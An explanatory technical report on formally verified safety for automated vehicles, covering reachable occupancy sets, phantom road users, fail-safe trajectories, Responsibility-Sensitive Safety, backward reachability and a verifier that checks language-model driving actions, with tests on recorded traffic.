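It removes a disc of this radius on each side of the car. The default values are a steering angle of 1.0 rad (57°) and a wheelbase of 1.8 m, which suits a very small car. For a car 1.8 m wide, they give a radius of about 0.26 m, so the step removes almost nothing unless the user enters values closer to those of ordinary cars. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering angle of 0.6 rad, the radius would be about 3 m.

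Right-of-way rules exclude parts of a junction from the predicted set. For each moment, the map supplies the area that a road user may occupy without violating someone else's priority, taking traffic lights into account. When an oncoming driver must yield before turning left, the predicted set therefore excludes the turn. Koschi and Althoff had no such priority data during their drives on public roads in 2019. As a result, the predicted set of an oncoming vehicle in one scene crossed the ego vehicle's lane, which contributed to the planner finding no safe trajectory.

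The last reduction concerns the ego vehicle itself. Drivers may not merge so closely in front of it that it could not stop in time if they braked hard. In the simpler case, the minimum gap is

d = v_ego² / (2a_ego) − v² / (2a) + v_ego · T,

where v and a are the other vehicle's speed and braking limit, v_ego and a_ego are those of the ego vehicle, and T is the ego vehicle's reaction delay, 1 s by default. If both drive at 10 m/s and can brake equally hard, d is the 10 m that the ego vehicle covers before it reacts. The algorithm removes this gap from the set of any vehicle that drives behind or beside the ego vehicle or could merge into its lane. It does not apply the rule to vehicles ahead in the same lane, because keeping that distance is the ego vehicle's own job.

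### Why the overlap still contains the true motion

For a car or a bicycle, the prediction is

O = O_acc ∩ O_lane ∩ O_prio \ (O_turn ∪ O_safe),

where the first three sets come from the disc, the driving corridor and the right of way, and the algorithm subtracts the turning discs and the safe gap. For a pedestrian it is O_acc ∩ O_speed ∩ O_prio.

O contains the true motion of any driver who respects all the limits. Each model enforces only some of the limits, so it permits everything this driver does and perhaps more. The driver's position therefore lies in every model's set, and so in their intersection. The algorithm has to make the subtracted sets too small rather than too large, or it might remove ground that the driver can reach. For instance, when the ego vehicle's future speed is uncertain, the algorithm uses the speed that makes the safe gap shortest.

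Separate models are fast to compute, and a computer can process them in parallel. A single model with all the limits in it would have equations that change abruptly whenever the car reached its top speed or the limit of its engine power. Althoff and Magdici found the reachable sets of such models too slow to compute while driving.

Leaving out a limit can only enlarge the intersection, so forgetting a traffic rule makes the automated vehicle more cautious. Althoff and Magdici point out that predictions from a finite number of simulated trajectories lack this property. But if the model includes a limit that a driver exceeds, such as an acceleration bound set too low, the set is too small and the proof does not cover that driver.

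To see how much unreachable ground their sets included, Althoff and Magdici compared the sets for a car at a road fork with a detailed simulation of a BMW 320i, including its suspension and tyres. A search over steering and pedal inputs brought the simulated car close to the borders of the predicted set in every half-second interval up to 3 s. The sets were therefore fairly tight for a driver willing to use all the grip of the tyres, which few drivers ever do.

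### Covering every moment in between

R(t) is the set at one instant, but the collision check covers whole intervals, so Koschi and Althoff compute R([t₁, t₂]), the union of R(t) over all t from t₁ to t₂. The interval contains infinitely many instants, so they enclose the union in a shape that can be computed from t₁ and t₂ alone. They form the convex hull of the constant-velocity positions at t₁ and t₂ (the smallest convex shape that contains both) and enlarge it in every direction by the radius at t₂.

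For the pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, the centre moves from 2.1 m to 2.8 m between 1.5 s and 2 s. Enlarging this line by 2 m gives a region from 0.1 m to 4.8 m ahead, whereas the true range during that half second under the acceleration limit is 0.8 m to 4.8 m. The extra 0.7 m results from the long interval. Steps of 0.1 s reduce it to 0.14 m but require five times as many sets. Althoff and Magdici suggest starting with steps of 0.5 s and halving only those intervals in which the ego vehicle's region touches another road user's.

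The last step enlarges the set of reachable positions to account for the road user's body. For a pedestrian, Koschi and Althoff add a disc. A car is a rectangle that may have turned, but the point model has no heading, so they bound the change in heading by arcsin(a_max t / v₀). At an initial speed of 10 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s², the bound is 24° after half a second. After 1.25 s the car could have stopped, and from then on the algorithm allows any heading. It stores the resulting sets as polygons because ellipses and boxes cannot represent a set that curves with the road or splits at a fork.

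### Limits from physics and limits from law

Some limits in these models are much more reliable than others. Koschi and Althoff attribute each limit to either physics or the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty on which many countries base their traffic law.

| Limit | Default value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in any direction | Car 8.0 m/s², cyclist 3.5 m/s², pedestrian 1.0 m/s² | Physics |
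| Top speed | Car 70 m/s, cyclist 12 m/s, pedestrian 2.0 m/s | Physics and a machine-safety standard |
| Engine power | Acceleration of cars falls above 7 m/s | Physics |
| Steering angle | 1.0 rad | Physics, and a ban on turning round within a lane |
| Speed on the given road | 1.2 times the speed limit | Law |
| Reversing | None | Law |
| Position | On the road, in lanes with the right direction | Law |
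| Right of way | No entry while others have priority | Law |
| Gap to the ego vehicle | No unsafe merging | Law |

Some of the limits labelled physical can be exceeded. Tyre friction does limit how hard a car can accelerate, brake or turn, but Althoff and Magdici used friction measurements to set that limit at 10 m/s², which is above the later default of 8 m/s². The pedestrian limit of 2.0 m/s is roughly the speed at which walking turns into running, so a person running for a bus exceeds it. In their 2017 paper on SPOT, an open-source program that implements the method, Koschi and Althoff wrote that nobody can violate the acceleration limit because it is physical. Their 2020 algorithm, however, includes a procedure for raising that limit when the sensors measure a higher value.

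When a road user breaks a legal limit, the software adjusts the limits for that road user alone. If a driver exceeds 1.2 times the speed limit, the next prediction uses the measured speed plus a margin. If a driver reverses or enters the oncoming lane, the software drops the corresponding rule and that driver's set grows. The software makes these changes only after the sensors detect the violation, so the sets computed before then are still based on the rule. How often real road users break these limits can only be determined by observation.

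Koschi and colleagues start with a predicted area made up of the pavement and any crossing where the pedestrian has priority. The software adds part of the road only once the pedestrian can no longer stop before it. It then extends the area into the road by the stopping distance v²/(2a), with a deceleration a of 0.6 m/s². If the pedestrian cannot stop within that distance either, or is already too far into the road, the software adds a strip 2 m wide straight across the road.

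Consider a pedestrian 3 m from the kerb who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, with no crossing nearby. Slowing at 0.6 m/s², they could stop within 1.6 m, so the predicted set ends at the kerb. Yet if they kept walking at the same speed, they would be 1.2 m into the road after 3 s. The software adds part of the road only after about 1 s of walking, when they are too close to the kerb to stop in time. In one recording, the predicted set for a pedestrian who had just stepped off the kerb did not include crossing the whole street. It did half a second later, after the pedestrian had taken one more step. Koschi and colleagues suggest switching such rules off in advance for, say, a child playing at the roadside.

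The guarantee therefore holds only if road users follow the assumed traffic rules and the physical assumptions are correct. The guarantee of *SanDRA*, the driving system built around a language model, likewise covers only behaviour consistent with the traffic rules it assumes.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

The predictions described so far start from a detected road user, but a parked lorry can hide a cyclist completely. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites a collision in San Francisco in February 2024, in which a Waymo vehicle struck a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck.

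Koschi and Althoff use phantom road users to stand in for hidden ones. They define the field of view as the area in which the sensors are guaranteed to detect everyone, so a hidden person can enter it only across its edge. The algorithm finds every place where this edge crosses a driving corridor, a cycle lane or a walking area, and places a phantom there if someone entering at that point could affect the ego vehicle.

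A phantom vehicle may be anywhere across the width of its lanes, at any speed from zero to the highest admissible speed. A phantom pedestrian may also face in any direction. The algorithm assumes a stationary obstacle, such as the end of a queue, ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. If several hidden places lie along the same route, the algorithm can often keep only the phantom nearest to the ego vehicle, because that phantom's set covers the threat from those behind it. It then predicts phantoms in the same way as detected road users.

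At a simulated junction in Munich with a sensor range of 33 m, the algorithm created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. On the public-road drives, it made predictions for about seven phantoms and five or six detected road users per planning step. But those drives did not really test how it handles hidden people, because the software used a fixed rectangle of 100 m by 60 m as the field of view and ignored anything that blocked the view inside it. The algorithm also creates no phantom for someone standing on the roadway between two parked cars unless the map marks that space as a walking area.

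Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, simulated the same drive with and without phantoms. The ego vehicle approached a T-junction at 9 m/s, and a container hid one arm of the main road until about 2 m before the merge. Without phantoms, the vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 s, then detected a car and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, it slowed down early and stopped to give way. When phantoms were used but the road was empty, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s and merged once it could see far enough.

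In the same simulations, the ego vehicle slowed more than it needed to when a passing car briefly hid a lane that had just been partly visible, because every phantom could have any speed regardless of what the sensors had seen a moment earlier. Newer methods use those earlier observations. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) intersects each newly hidden area with a prediction of what the previous one could have contained. Nyberg and Tumova's group does this with reachable sets. At each step, the planner computes every state a hidden road user could have reached, then removes those the sensors would now detect.

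Suppose a parked lorry hides 10 m of a lane with a 50 km/h limit, and the sensors have watched both ends for several seconds without seeing anyone. A car 4.5 m long could still be behind the lorry, but it can have moved at most 5.5 m while hidden. Even if it accelerated from rest at 8 m/s², it would emerge at no more than 9.4 m/s. An ordinary phantom at the same spot could be moving at 16.7 m/s.

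*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses phantom sets to determine how fast the ego vehicle may approach a blind junction, and tests the method in simulation and with real vehicles. As with visible road users, the protection is limited to lawful behaviour. Nyberg and colleagues aim to avoid hidden road users who follow the rules, so their guarantee does not cover a car that emerges from behind a lorry at twice the speed limit.

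### How long the computation takes

The planner needs a new set whenever the sensors update, so each set must be computed quickly. Althoff and Magdici's 2016 program took 0.17 to 0.19 s to predict one car over 3 s. Koschi and colleagues' program took 23 ms to predict a pedestrian over 2 s with time steps of 0.1 s, and 5 ms with time steps of 0.5 s. Both programs ran in MATLAB, which is usually slower than compiled code.

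The compiled version in Koschi and Althoff's test car took 9.86 ms on average to predict all road users over a horizon of 2 s, on a processor that the engineers had slowed to 1.2 GHz to save power. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of road users and time intervals. The average is well below the 20 ms available for each cycle at 50 predictions a second, but the standard deviation was 12.02 ms, which, with that average, means that some cycles took longer than 20 ms. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the slow cycles to other software on the same computer. They left out an optional final step that trims the sets to account for interaction between vehicles, for example because a car cannot drive through a stationary one.

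More general models take longer to compute. Das and Ornik studied a small-scale car whose steering and acceleration responses are themselves uncertain by 10% to 18%. Enclosing its motion over 1.65 s took 0.457 s with CORA, a standard toolbox for reachability analysis. They note that a planner often needs only the car's farthest reach towards the ego vehicle. Their method therefore picks one version of the car that reaches almost as far as possible in that direction and computes the set for that version alone, which takes 0.154 s. In the directions they report, the result fell short of the full enclosure by at most 4.8%, or about 9 cm. Because the faster set can be too small, it may not contain everything the car could do, so a planner that needs that guarantee would have to add a margin.

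## How does a vehicle check its plan against these sets?

Occupancy sets soon grow large enough to block the road, so while driving, the vehicle checks only the start of each plan and an emergency manoeuvre that could follow it. It repeats this check in every planning cycle.

### A short piece of plan and a way out

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, let the planner propose an intended trajectory that can be long and comfortable and needs to avoid only the most likely motion of other people. The verifier then looks for the last point on this trajectory from which the vehicle can still escape, whatever the others do within the assumed limits. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which typically ends in a standstill. The vehicle may execute the intended trajectory up to that point, followed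 by the fail-safe trajectory, only if both parts stay clear of the sets.

The time-to-react is the longest time the vehicle can follow the intended trajectory and still have a guaranteed escape. In the earlier example, the pedestrian is 2 m from the kerb, and the car is 20 m from the crossing line and moving at 10 m/s. If the car can only brake, at 4 m/s² and without delay, its time-to-react is about 0.3 s. Braking at that moment stops it a little over 4 m short of the line, just outside the area the pedestrian could reach by then.

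The car will often not need to brake, because the sensors measure again before the 0.3 s are over. If the pedestrian has slowed down, the new set is smaller and the verifier can attach a fail-safe trajectory that starts later. If no new plan passes, the vehicle follows the previously verified plan, including its emergency part. It returns to normal driving as soon as another plan passes.

Pek and colleagues place the verifier between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes. The verifier needs only the planned trajectory and the detected road users, so engineers can rewrite the planner without certifying it again. The prototype has a few thousand lines of code, few enough for tools to check it against its specification. A redundant memory holds the last fail-safe trajectory, which the car can still follow if the verifier's computer fails.

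Pek and Althoff's verifier tries braking first, because passengers usually prefer it. If braking is not enough, it considers a swerve into the next lane. For a car with no sideways speed, the swerve requires a sideways acceleration of

a = 2d / (t − δ)²,

where d is the distance to the next lane, t is the time until the car would enter an occupancy set at constant speed, and δ is the steering delay. With d = 3.5 m and δ = 0.3 s, the swerve needs 4.9 m/s² if 1.5 s remain. If only 1.2 s remain it needs 8.6 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 8 m/s² that Pek and Althoff set. Tyres share their grip between steering and braking, so the verifier also reduces the braking it allows during the swerve. It then smooths the manoeuvre by convex optimization, a form of optimization that software can solve quickly and without getting stuck on a poor solution. In the three experiments that Pek and Althoff describe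 in detail, verification took 13 to 26 ms.

### Staying safe beyond the horizon

A fail-safe trajectory of 5 s is of little use if a crash becomes unavoidable in the sixth second. Its final state has to be one in which the vehicle can remain safe. Write F(t) for the states in which the ego vehicle touches no occupancy set at time t. The *invariably safe set* is

S(t) = { x ∈ F(t) : some way of driving keeps the vehicle in F(t′) for every t′ > t }.

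A car that follows a lorry much too closely is in F(t) because it has not hit anything, but it may be outside S(t) because it could not stop in time if the lorry braked. The time-to-react is the last moment at which the intended trajectory is still inside S(t). Every fail-safe trajectory must end inside S(t).

Computing S(t) exactly is very difficult, so Pek and Althoff use two simple conditions, either of which is enough. The vehicle must be far enough behind whatever is in front to brake in time or to swerve into an adjacent lane. With their settings, a vehicle travelling at 12.5 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 23.3 m to brake or 15.4 m to swerve. These conditions err only on the cautious side, by leaving out some safe states.

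The argument that the vehicle stays safe indefinitely is an induction over planning cycles. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If it is following a verified trajectory in one cycle, it also has one for the next, because it either switches to a new plan that passes verification or, if none passes, keeps the old trajectory, which leads to an invariably safe state.

The second case requires the old trajectory to still be safe, but the verifier checked it only against the old sets. Gruber and Althoff point out in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that the new set for a given moment normally lies inside the old one, because later measurements only rule possibilities out. Their algorithm therefore reuses old sets, which saves time at busy junctions. But if a driver breaks one of the assumed limits, the algorithm must discard the old sets and compute larger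 ones. A larger set may overlap the stored escape route, and then the induction no longer guarantees the vehicle's safety.

The full guarantee has these premises:

- The sensors detect every road user who matters, or phantom road users stand in for the hidden ones.
- Measurement errors stay within their assumed bounds, and the map is correct.
- Other people stay within the physical and legal limits of the motion models.
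- Drivers behind the ego vehicle keep a safe distance. The verifier ignores followers in the ego vehicle's own lane.
- The ego vehicle's brakes, steering and tyres perform as assumed, and its deviations from the plan stay within the margin added for them.
- The vehicle starts in a safe state, and the verifier either works correctly or leaves a stored fail-safe trajectory that the car can still execute.
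- A vehicle standing still in a permitted place counts as safe. A pedestrian's occupancy set keeps growing and eventually reaches any parked car, so without this premise no state would be safe forever.

### Why the guarantee leaves out collisions that others cause

No vehicle can rule out every collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane highway. The car cannot escape if the neighbouring drivers steer into it. They write that a car could avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

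Legal safety therefore covers only collisions that the ego vehicle causes. If a driver cuts in recklessly or runs into the ego vehicle from behind, Pek and Althoff hold that driver accountable for breaking a traffic rule. They add that if a verified vehicle collides, one can prove that someone else violated the rules. But that conclusion also depends on all the other premises, because an undetected pedestrian or a worn brake can lead to a collision in which nobody else broke a rule.

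When the software enlarges the set for a road user who has broken a rule, it also looks for a new escape. It may well find one, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Legal safety is therefore narrower than what most people mean by safety, because a vehicle could satisfy the guarantee and still fatally hit a pedestrian who runs into the road against the rules.

The fail-safe trajectory can also endanger others. Hard braking may surprise a driver who is following too closely, and the verifier does not account for this risk because the law makes the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance.

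### The 127 driving experiments

Pek and Althoff tested their verifier in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. They describe three kinds of test.

For the first kind, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. They put a foam dummy of a car somewhere in the lane. In the run they report, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards the dummy. At the time-to-react, 7 s, the car switched to a fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the dummy.

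In the cut-in tests, the other car was simulated in the BMW's software. It started in the left lane about 45 m away at 13.9 m/s, moved into the BMW's lane and braked hard. The real BMW, driving at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder after 3.25 s, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². Swerving let the BMW wait one time step (0.25 s) longer before acting than braking would have.

In the pedestrian tests, a foam figure stood near the right edge of the lane. The car's sensors detected the figure, but its motion was simulated. The software treated it as a person who walked into the lane at 1.5 m/s and ignored the car. Pek and Althoff timed the simulated step into the lane to coincide with the time-to-react, so that braking alone would not be enough. The BMW changed lanes at 12.2 m/s, passed the figure and stopped. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the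 experiments.

These tests are good evidence that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories, that the computation can finish in time, and that the verifier can override a planner that would otherwise cause a crash. They provide almost no evidence about whether people stay inside their occupancy sets, because the researchers decided how everyone else moved. The scenes were also simple, with one dummy or simulated road user in each example. Even if the 127 trials were independent, the absence of collisions would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.3% of similar trials end in a collision.

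Pek and colleagues tested the verifier on more complicated scenes, using recordings of critical urban traffic situations. The simulated ego vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports the same result with a planner based on machine learning. Pek and Althoff also ran the verifier on recordings of a human driver in commuter traffic to see how often it would intervene.

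### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, introduced the best-known alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give way rather than insist on priority, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For each kind of traffic situation, RSS turns these rules into a condition that software can check immediately and a *proper response* that the vehicle must start when the condition is about to fail.

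For one car following another, the condition is a minimum distance:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and must then brake by at least b_r, while the front car brakes by at most b_f. The formula subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance from the rear car's longest. A gap at least this large rules out a collision because, when b_r is smaller than b_f, the gap is smallest either at the start or once the rear car has stopped.

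Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². If both cars drive at 10 m/s, then

d_min = 3.0 + 0.09 + 14.05 − 6.25 = 10.9 m.

The safe-gap formula in the set-based software gives 9.25 m for the same values, because it assumes that the rear car holds its speed during the delay. The two methods are therefore nearly the same on a single lane. They also share an inductive proof and an emergency manoeuvre that is always available. They differ mainly in complicated scenes, where set-based verification computes occupancy sets for whatever scene the car is in, while RSS needs a rule for each type of scene. Hasuo warns that the number of scenes is huge and that proving even a simple rule takes work. However, RSS takes little computation, because the vehicle works out the limit that each other car places on its acceleration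 and obeys the strictest one.

Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees, because it assumes that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not. They also object that RSS has no formal specification, which makes it hard to verify a trajectory during driving.

The objection about common sense also applies to their own method, since legal safety assumes that others follow traffic rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had addressed it in 2017, before Pek and Althoff wrote, by arguing that a driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all. If b_f were infinite, the last term of the formula would vanish and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 17.1 m in the example. They want regulators to choose values that everyone can rely on. If the front car brakes harder than the chosen value, at 10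 m/s² instead of 8, the 10.9 m gap is 1.25 m too short, and in the worst case that the rule allows, the rear car hits it at about 3 m/s.

Pek and Althoff's objection about formal specification is weaker now than when they made it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also notes that the RSS rules lacked a logical formalization, and provides one for part of them. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends formal RSS proofs to intersections and gives an algorithm that derives the conditions these proofs need.

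Both RSS and set-based verification depend on sensors. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), which uses RSS as one component, notes that RSS assumes a system that never malfunctions and detects all road users perfectly. Gruber and Althoff state the same assumption about detection for set-based verification.

### Working backwards from a collision

The occupancy sets in these checks come from forward reachability, which starts from where a person is now. Backward reachability instead starts from a collision and computes all the earlier states from which another driver could force that collision. The ego vehicle then has to stay out of those states.

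Suppose the ego vehicle and another car drive side by side. Within a second or two, the other car's forward set covers the ego vehicle's lane, unless a rule excludes lane changes. A fail-safe trajectory has to avoid that whole set with one manoeuvre fixed in advance. Backward reachability accounts for the ego vehicle's ability to watch the other car and respond. If the other car swerves left, the ego vehicle can swerve left too, and if the other car brakes, the ego vehicle can respond differently. A state is safe as long as a suitable response exists at every moment, so this method forbids fewer states than avoiding the whole forward set.

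*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) computes these states with the Hamilton–Jacobi method. The relative state x of the two cars contains the distance between them, their relative heading and their speeds. A function V(x) measures how close the cars come to a collision if the other driver does everything to cause one and the ego vehicle does everything to prevent it. The states to avoid are those with V(x) ≤ 0. Solving a partial differential equation backwards in time from the collision states gives V.

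While driving, the car looks V up in a stored table. When V falls to a small threshold, the controller may choose only steering and braking commands u that satisfy

min over the other driver's actions of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, action) ≥ 0,

where f gives the rate of change of x. This means that V cannot fall any further, whatever the other driver does. Among the permitted commands, the controller picks the one that stays closest to the original plan, so it intervenes as little as possible.

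Leung and colleagues needed roughly 70 hours to compute the table for seven state variables on a coarse grid of about 10 million points. Each further variable multiplies the computation, so the table covers only one other car at a time. Checking cars separately can miss situations where each car blocks the escape that the other leaves open to the ego vehicle. For a guarantee without a time limit, Leung and colleagues also had to assume that the other car is no faster or more powerful than the ego vehicle.

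Leung and colleagues tested the controller on a full-size car at about 8 m/s, in a manoeuvre where two cars side by side have to swap lanes. For safety, the other car was either a virtual car that a person steered by joystick or a remote-controlled model at one-tenth scale. The human drivers swerved carelessly towards the test car, which moved aside. In theory V should never have become negative, but it did for a while with every controller they compared. They attributed this to differences between the mathematical model of the car and the real car. No crash followed, but the proof no longer applied once V was negative. In some faster trials the test car also swerved completely out of its lane, so they added a constraint for a wall at the roadside.

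Backward reachability does not use traffic rules, so it protects even against a driver who tries to cause a crash. This protection goes beyond legal safety, at least when only two cars are involved.

### Putting the check around a learned planner

All these methods can supervise a planner whose inner workings nobody can verify. Hasuo describes the general design, called the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives for comfort and progress, and a decision module switches to a simple controller with a proven emergency response when a safety condition is about to fail. The proof needs to cover only the simple controller and the switch. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for proving such designs safe and applies it to a car that has to pull over.

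*SanDRA* uses this idea to check driving actions proposed by a large language model. The software describes the scene to the model in words, and the model returns three actions, ranked from best to worst. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane. The software translates the action into a logical formula, such as "acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² and the ego vehicle stays in its lane". It then computes which states the ego vehicle can reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the other road users' sets. If no such state remains at some time step, the software rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, the ego vehicle executes a fail-safe trajectory.

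In one recorded scene, the ego vehicle was approaching a traffic light at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first. When the software assumed the most likely motion of the other vehicles, the reachable set for that action became empty after 2.4 s because the car ahead blocked all of it. Changing lanes at constant speed also failed. Slowing down in the same lane passed, even when the software used occupancy sets. Once the software also required compliance with three German traffic rules, no action passed and the ego vehicle planned a fail-safe stop.

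The developers then used a highway simulator to compare several versions with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model. The table gives the share of runs without a collision. Each figure comes from 30 runs of 6 s, three from each of ten starting situations.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic | Time steps with emergency action |
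|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, occupancy sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, occupancy sets and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

Replacing the most likely trajectories with sets removed every collision and left the number of emergency actions about the same. Adding traffic rules made emergency actions several times more common, mainly because the ego vehicle began most runs too close to the car in front.

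SanDRA over-approximates the states that the ego vehicle can reach, so an action is certainly unsafe if this set is empty. If the set is not empty, the real car may still be unable to drive any trajectory inside it. Safety therefore depends on the trajectory that a planner finds there and on the fail-safe trajectory. Speed is also a problem. The check took 0.033 s on average, but GPT-4o needed 5.56 s to answer, during which a car at 10 m/s travels more than 50 m. A much smaller model took 0.67 s. The developers have not tried the system in a real car.

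Public descriptions of deployed systems are less exact. The onboard layer that checks trajectories in Waymo's taxis is partly learned, so it comes with no proof of the kind Pek and Althoff give. Mobileye publicly promotes RSS, and Hasuo mentions a software library that contains some RSS rules and works with driving simulators. A published rule or library does not by itself show that a car on the road runs the check, or which braking values it assumes for others.

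## Do real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians stay inside the sets?

In the BMW experiments, the researchers decided how the other road users moved, so checking whether real people stay inside their occupancy sets requires recordings of real traffic. Researchers predict a set from each recorded moment and then check whether the recorded person stayed inside it. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has published two such tests, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians, and nobody left a set in either.

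### Two tests without a miss

Althoff and Magdici used recordings from a 600 m stretch of US highway 101 in Los Angeles, where eight cameras on nearby buildings tracked the traffic from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on 15 June 2005. They predicted the ground that a vehicle might cover in the 2 s after each recorded moment, in steps of 0.4 s, and found that all 1,074 vehicles stayed within the predicted areas.

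The limits in this test were generous. Cars could accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 10 m/s², about as hard as tyres allow, so the reachable positions after 2 s filled a disc of radius 20 m, minus any part that lay off the road. In practice, a driver could leave the set only by exceeding 30 m/s (just above the speed limit of 65 mph), reversing or leaving the road. Few people do any of these in morning traffic. Two vehicles that Althoff and Magdici took from the same recordings for another experiment were moving at only 12.0 and 15.9 m/s. The highway had no junctions, so the test did not cover right of way.

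Koschi and colleagues tested their predicted sets on 400 recorded pedestrians over 2 s, in steps of 0.1 s, and all 400 stayed inside. Eleven were recorded from a moving car, and 389 came from a public dataset of people walking along a street in Zurich. The sets assumed a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s² and a maximum speed of 2.0 m/s, which are much closer to everyday behaviour than the limits for cars.

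However, the test included only people who were walking. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s and stops within a second ends up 0.7 m behind where they would have been at constant speed, while the disc for 0.6 m/s² extends only 0.3 m behind that point. Measurement margins made the actual sets somewhat larger, but a test in which many people stopped abruptly would probably have produced misses.

Koschi and colleagues also cite the Zurich recordings as the source of their acceleration limit. If the limit came from the same people it was tested on, we would expect them to stay within it. The test covered only the sets based on physical motion. Koschi and colleagues illustrated the rules that keep pedestrians off the road with a few examples, but did not measure how often pedestrians follow those rules.

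### What zero misses prove

If a share p of all cases are misses, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 0.28% for 1,074 vehicles and 0.75% for 400 pedestrians. The highway result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of one vehicle in 400, which is high for a safety argument because a car in city traffic can meet hundreds of other vehicles in a day.

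The real uncertainty is larger, because the cases were not independent. Drivers in a queue copy each other's speed, and all drove on the same road on the same morning. Making more predictions per person doesn't reduce this uncertainty much. Koschi and colleagues predicted the 11 pedestrians "for a total of 7008 s", which is presumably 3,504 overlapping predictions of 2 s each. If one of the 11 had been a runner, many of those predictions would have failed together. Excluding the Zurich pedestrians because the limit came from them would leave only these 11 people, for whom the upper bound is 24%.

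Such a bound also applies only to similar traffic. When Dong and colleagues adapted the traffic-rule sets to their own 1,000 scenes, the sets missed one vehicle in six. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that simpler shapes, circles with a fixed radius of 2 m, also missed people. Their coverage rate was 98.1% at the shortest of four prediction horizons and 72.1% at the longest.

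### Four drives near Munich

The 2019 drives on public roads give a broader picture of how people behave. On Wednesday 13 March, between 1:30 and 5 p.m., Koschi and Althoff drove a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times. The route included urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. The software predicted other road users' movements up to 3 s ahead during the drives, but Koschi and Althoff planned the ego vehicle's trajectories afterwards because they did not yet have official approval to let the software drive.

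At each planning step, the software compared every detected road user with the assumed limits and revised any limit that the measurements contradicted. The shares below refer to 90,779 motorized vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists.

| Assumption | Initial limit | Share revised | Mean revised limit | Most extreme revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, motorized vehicles | 8.0 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.50 m/s² | 15.14 m/s² |
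| Acceleration, pedestrians | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² | 7.41 m/s² |
| Acceleration, cyclists | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.57 m/s² | 7.89 m/s² |
| Speed, pedestrians | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s | 6.78 m/s |
| Speed, cyclists | 12.0 m/s | 0.27% | 12.92 m/s | 13.48 m/s |
| Speed as a multiple of the legal limit, motorized vehicles | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.43 | 3.36 |
| No reversing, motorized vehicles | – | 2.01% | – | – |
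| Staying on mapped lanes, motorized vehicles | – | 2.27% | – | – |
| Staying on mapped lanes, cyclists | – | 31.07% | – | – |

The software seems to have counted each road user again at every planning step, since it made 163,715 detections in 29,818 steps, or five to six per step. A jogger in view for ten seconds could then account for dozens of revisions. The 6.91% is therefore probably a share of observations, and the share of pedestrians who ever exceeded the limit could be higher or lower.

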